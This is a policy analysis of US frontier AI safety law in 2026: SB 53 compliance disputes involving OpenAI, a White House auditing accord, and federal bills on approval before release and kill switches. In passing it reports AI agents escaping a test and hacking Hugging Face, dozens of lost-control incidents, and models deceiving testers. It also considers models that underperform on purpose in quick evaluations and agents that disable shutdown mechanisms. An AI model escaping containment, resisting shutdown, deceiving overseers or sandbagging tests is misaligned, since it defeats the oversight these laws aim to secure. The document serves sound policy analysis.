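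Publication limits this. Journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the two frameworks, and the second developer would have to explain its sentence to a legislature that could replace SB 53 with a stricter law. Each transparency report must also summarise the risk assessments and their results, which would embarrass a developer that had done none. But this pressure works only if people read the documents and the company cares what they think.

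A developer can also weaken its framework when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a model reaches a threshold that requires costly safeguards. The developer raises the threshold on 1 June and releases the model the next day. As SB 53 is worded, the developer has until 1 July to publish the change and its justification, so the public could be using the model for four weeks before learning that the threshold had changed. The transparency report might reveal the change earlier, but it only has to contain summaries. Requiring developers to publish a weaker threshold before it takes effect would prevent this delay without giving the state any say over the threshold.

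### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI had rated as high. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar behaviour in models with that rating, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

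OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report.

That reply shows how hard it can be to enforce a standard that a company wrote for itself. OpenAI may have meant all along what it said in February. But if a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the framework binds it only where the wording is clear. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write precisely. SB 53 has no such rule, and it permits good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which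 may protect a company that believed its own reading.

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new legal requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assess each new model for four risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier has different safeguards.

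The Midas Project made its second accusation in September. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without giving a tier for any of the four risks in the accompanying reports. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, the older policy does not include an assessment of loss of control.

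OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

The second accusation looks stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. Anyone can check whether a report contains a tier. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it did assign them, it has to explain why its transparency reports did not summarise the results. It could still argue that the older assessments covered the same risks in different terms, but that is hard to argue for loss of control if the older policy does not assess it.

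Even if a court found three violations, the penalties could not exceed $3 million. The attorney general appears not to have brought a case over either accusation. Under the Illinois law, an auditor would have to state whether the missing tiers were a material deviation, so from 2028 someone who has seen the internal documents should at least give an answer in a similar dispute.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the design to Fortune: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The Midas Project could make its September accusation only because OpenAI had chosen fairly specific rules, with tiers that the group could check the company's conduct against.

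### The hack that was not an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack involved roughly 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days, but there were no reports of injuries and no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

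State senator Scott Wiener wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047, before he wrote SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener considers the choice of the narrower law a mistake. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

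On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that predate SB 53. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) says the suit is about testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and mentions no claim under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 of them to the public.

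OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office.

The older laws allow the attorney general to ask for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, while SB 53 provides only for penalties after a violation. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller than those under SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both entities, the total would be $400,000, but it might count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants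 OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures, without company names, from 1 January 2027. Those figures may be a poor measure of how often developers lose control of their models. Of the 80 or more incidents in the complaint, the law required a report only for those that hurt someone, caused harm on a catastrophic scale, or involved a model deceiving OpenAI outside a test designed to provoke deception.

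## The White House accord and the bills in Congress: outside auditors and approval before release

California, New York and Illinois can punish a frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework, but their laws do not let officials stop a model before its release. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors, and several bills in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model. Congress has passed none of these bills. They all lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

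### What the six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making them binding.

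At first the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
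| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could therefore have little to check in January, or could help the company write the standards and then have to judge its own work.

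Stan also points out that the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign an audit contract on 31 December, receive the report in 2028 and still have kept its promise. None of the five commitments requires companies to publish the results, and New York's hiring audits illustrate the risk of that. The accord has no penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk only bad publicity and the administration's displeasure.

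The accord's main advantage is speed. Illinois will not require outside audits of frontier developers until 2028, and a federal law would probably take at least as long to have any effect. If the auditors start work in January, they will at least learn which records they need and which the companies don't keep.

### Federal checks that already exist

The administration already reviews some models before release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary framework for federal agencies to assess frontier models for national security risks. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release.

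The same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to export its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. It used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights.

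A company may hesitate to refuse a voluntary review because the government has shown that it can restrict a model by other means. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, describes a bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. But export law was not designed for this purpose. It controls what leaves the country, and a model can do just as much damage at home. Companies also have no published test for judging in advance whether a model will pass.

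### Three bills compared

Three proposals would replace this arrangement with a statute. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
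| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Model must meet federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Maloy is the only Republican among the five. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release on Targeted News Service, which describes the bill's target as the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE draft follows that idea more literally than Schiff's own bill, because the draft's evaluators would be government staff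 working inside the companies.

The bills also differ in when they require testing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval before it releases a model. The SAFE draft requires tests before "internal or external deployment", so it would also cover a model that only the company's own engineers use. The FRONTIER Act's approach is closer to a financial audit, which recurs whether or not the company has released anything.

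### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced in July 2026, shows how such a law could assign duties by size. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised version. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates:

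| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed organisation assess its safety measures continuously |

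A developer must meet both conditions to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $30 billion on AI in three years but earned only $4 billion would be one of the biggest developers in the world, yet no licensed organisation would have to assess it. Young AI companies often spend far more than they earn, so some large developers could avoid assessment this way.

The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the law would not cover that model unless Congress amended it.

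The July version had stricter rules for reporting incidents than California's law. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face did not meet California's threshold, but it would probably have counted as a loss of control under the July version.

### What a verifier would decide

The yearly audit in the July version, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether the developer has followed its own framework. For the very large developers, an independent verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so it could object to an easy test that the auditor would have to accept.

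"Good enough" has a definition in the bill. The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

$1 trillion / 1,000 = $1 billion

so the model passes easily. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 25, with an expected loss of $40 billion.

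That test is lenient, because a developer could leave out a $10 million safeguard that would halve the risk and still pass, as long as the benefits outweighed the risk without it. The EU's medical device rules would not allow this, because they require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who would suffer the catastrophe.

The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. One competent verifier could put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10, for an expected loss of $100 billion, while another could put it at 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of $100 million. A company that can choose its verifier would prefer the one with the lower estimate.

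### Who has to prove what

The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the procedure described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days, and then a final order, which would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

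If a verifier concludes on 1 March that a model could help an amateur release a nerve agent, it has until 4 March to refer the case. If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 6 March, that order lasts until 20 April, and a final order issued on 20 April lasts until 19 July. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. A developer that ignores the order faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, which is more than a third of daily revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

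*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the July bill, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement powers. But the Secretary could use those powers only after finding a danger. An approval rule such as the MONITOR Act's puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive.

If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the model never helps with a biological weapon, the rule of three implies that it could still help as often as once in 1,000 attempts. Under the July version, the developer could release the model because nobody has found an imminent risk. Under an approval rule, the regulator could refuse until the developer had better evidence. Under the SAFE draft, the outcome would depend on the federal standard. If the standard required a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests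 without a failure.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have made it harder still to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government would have had to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this might leave the government with less legal power to stop a dangerous model than it has today. The draft also did not require evaluators to be licensed. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

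An approval rule would have done little to prevent the incidents of July 2026, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real systems during tests, before any decision to release them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that this was why Representative Suhas Subramanyam called in August for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act.

### Limits on growth and liability in the SAFE draft

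The SAFE draft goes furthest in regulating development itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require developers to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing a model. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban AI research that runs entirely without people.

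A limit on inputs such as computation is easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because a developer can measure computation during training but not what the finished model will be able to do. Suppose CAISI allowed a developer's models to improve by no more than ten percentage points on a hacking test every six months. If a new model scored 25 points higher, the developer would find out that it had broken the limit only after training the model. A limit on computation would avoid this problem but would miss improvements that come from better methods.

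The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, would have a clearer claim against a developer whose agents broke into its systems, since neither company intended the attack. Shavell's argument for combining liability with regulation suggests that the threat of a lawsuit should make a company the size of OpenAI more careful about break-ins, but that preventing a pandemic has to depend mostly on the safety standards.

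### A switch that has to work

The AI Kill Switch Act is the simplest of the proposals and the only one that consists mainly of a required safety mechanism. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

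Throttling a model limits how fast it works or how many tasks it takes on. Suspending it stops the model but lets the developer restart it later, while a shutdown ends its operation. The milder options matter because customers may depend on the model. If a hospital uses it to check prescriptions, a sudden shutdown could itself cause harm, while a slowdown would give staff time to return to manual checks.

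To prove that it can do this, a developer would first need a complete list of where the model is running, including copies at cloud companies and on its researchers' computers. It would then have to run drills to show that the stop command reaches every copy. If the model ran on 20,000 servers and the command worked on 99.9% of them, 20 servers would keep running. With 50 agents on each, 1,000 agents would still be active, more than the number that attacked Hugging Face.

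The switch also has to run on machines that the model cannot change. An agent that can edit its monitoring software might disable the shutdown command, perhaps because the command interferes with its task. Drills with a cooperative model would not reveal this, so testers should include a model instructed to resist. Even a year of weekly drills without a failure would be weak evidence. By the rule of three, 52 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, even if the drills were independent.

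Someone also has to notice the problem before a shutdown can begin. If a company takes 60 hours to discover an attack, about as long as the one on Hugging Face lasted, it hardly matters whether the shutdown takes ten seconds or ten minutes. The bill would therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor, such as those in the EU's code of practice. The bill could do little about a stolen model, because the thief would control the servers.

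### From a ban on state rules to a federal floor

The sponsors of these bills have changed their position on state laws several times in 2026. Earlier, in the summer of 2025, Obernolte supported a moratorium that would have overridden nearly all state laws specifically about AI. LawAI, a legal research group, says the moratorium would have replaced them with "essentially nothing".

| Proposal | Effect on state law |
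|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on state regulation of AI model development |
| First FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ban on new state duties concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, as of December 2026 | Stronger state laws stay in force |

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act draft in early June. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. It left states free to regulate how people use AI, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers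 to publish summaries of their training data, and that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

LawAI thought Congress should not pass the draft but called a similar bill with narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers "an excellent first step". The July FRONTIER Act moved in that direction. It would have overridden state rules on only three subjects, though these covered the main duties in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the sponsors named as targets.

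The narrower version could still have left gaps. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. California and Illinois treat it as a large developer, so it must publish a safety framework, and from 2028 Illinois will require an outside audit. But its AI spending is below the $1 billion minimum for the federal large tier. The July version would have overridden these state duties and replaced them only with reports on its models and incidents.

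The July bill would also have done less for whistleblowers than the earlier draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the draft's provisions, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* found that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's whistleblower protections might have survived, since they were not among the three subjects.

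The best argument for overriding state laws is that developers would have one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, praised its uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A developer that has to report one incident to four governments in four formats has less staff time to deal with the incident itself. But Congress could solve that problem by having agencies accept the same report, without lowering the standard anywhere.

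The December proposals treat federal law as a minimum. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This approach is safer when nobody knows which rules work, because states can make up for a weak federal law. It also gives companies less reason to support a federal bill, because relief from state laws was the main benefit they stood to gain.

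### Are there enough auditors?

Very few people can audit a frontier developer. An auditor has to understand how the models work, be able to attack them, and know where a company might deceive itself about a problem. Most people with this experience work for the developers or used to. The six companies in the accord will now compete for this small group, and Illinois will add to the demand in 2028.

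Skilled outsiders can find things that a company has missed. OpenAI gave outside researchers deep access for METR's October 2026 review of how the company monitors its own AI agents, and the review found several gaps. But such a review takes unusual skill and cooperation, and if a law required one from every large developer, many of the reviews could be less thorough.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, says the bill would build "a competitive marketplace" of verifiers. More auditors would probably enter the market if developers had to hire them. But competition could also make them lenient, because developers choose their verifier and can switch to another.

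The July version contained some protection against this. A verifier would need a federal licence, and would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The auditors of New York's hiring software face no comparable penalty.

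But a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives it a reason to list every weakness it can think of, and a developer who receives 200 recommendations learns little about which to fix first. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by requiring verifiers to rank their findings.

Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, would not depend on the developer for their income. But they would come from the same small pool of experts, the government usually pays much less than an AI company, and they might want to work for the company later. The most realistic option may be a mixed system in which government staff choose private specialists and assign them to companies, and the companies pay into a common fund. The factory audits in Gujarat used a similar arrangement.

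### Would the regulator become a bottleneck?

All three proposals depend on an office that does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July version created the Under Secretary in a single line of the definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is significant. They would also receive incident reports and keep a register of developers.

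Approval before release would need far more staff. Suppose 12 developers each release six new or substantially changed models a year, and each review takes four specialists six weeks. The 72 reviews would take 1,728 weeks of specialist work. If each specialist works 46 weeks a year, the office would need about 38 specialists. With 20, it could finish only 38 reviews a year, and the backlog would grow by 34 models a year.

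The office could shorten the queue by varying the depth of its reviews. If half of the models needed only a four-week check by one specialist, the total would fall to 1,008 weeks of work, or about 22 specialists. Mougan and colleagues recommend this approach for evaluations in general, but its weakness is that a model may do badly on purpose in the quick test. The office could also approve some updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. Otherwise a developer that found a dangerous flaw might have to wait for permission to release the fix.

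Congress would also have to decide what happens when a review runs late. Automatic approval after 60 days would release models that an understaffed office hadn't finished reviewing, while an indefinite wait would let officials block a model without giving a reason. A reasonable compromise would be to let the office extend the deadline only if it states in writing what evidence is missing.

### Open models and smaller companies

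A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot throttle the model, recall it or find out who is using it. The Kill Switch Act, read strictly, could therefore make it illegal to release the most powerful models openly. Researchers and small companies would lose models they can study and adapt without permission. An American rule also would not stop people from downloading a similar model from a developer abroad.

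The case for a check before release is strongest for these models, however, because it is the last chance to prevent harm. If testers find a serious flaw in a model that runs on the company's servers, the company can add a filter the same day, which it can't do for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The July FRONTIER Act reflected this by listing the release of a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This would let a developer publish a model once it had good evidence that the model would be safe even without later controls.

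Another objection is that these duties protect the largest companies from competition. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits, and a company may support a rule that burdens it if the rule hurts its rivals more. For example, a $5 million audit would equal 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

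Obernolte's office replies that the bill's duties apply only to companies that invest heavily in AI, so smaller companies can focus on building technology. The objection is weak against the July version, which requires an audit only if a company spends at least $1 billion in three years. An expense of $5 million is at most half a percent of that spending. The objection is stronger against an approval rule, where most of the cost comes from waiting. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and waits three months for approval loses $60 million, while a large company can keep selling its older models.

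### Eighteen months

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until 1 January 2029. The July FRONTIER Act would have given large developers one year to publish their frameworks and hire their auditors.

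Some delay is reasonable. The EU set a date for its high-risk rules before the technical standards were ready, and then had to postpone the rules by 16 months. CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards before companies could comply with them. But the models may change a great deal in the meantime, as sandbox violations did when they fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. A standard that fits today's models could be far too strict or far too weak by 2029.

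The SAFE draft partly deals with this by giving the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. But the evaluators couldn't supply the evidence for using that power until more than a year later, and a model could become dangerous in that time without anyone in government knowing.

Congress could set earlier start dates for the duties that do not depend on new standards. A developer can report that it has lost control of a model, keep its logs and let an evaluator into the building without a federal test method. If these duties began after 90 days, the evaluators could spend the remaining 15 months learning how the companies work, and would use some of that knowledge in writing the standards.
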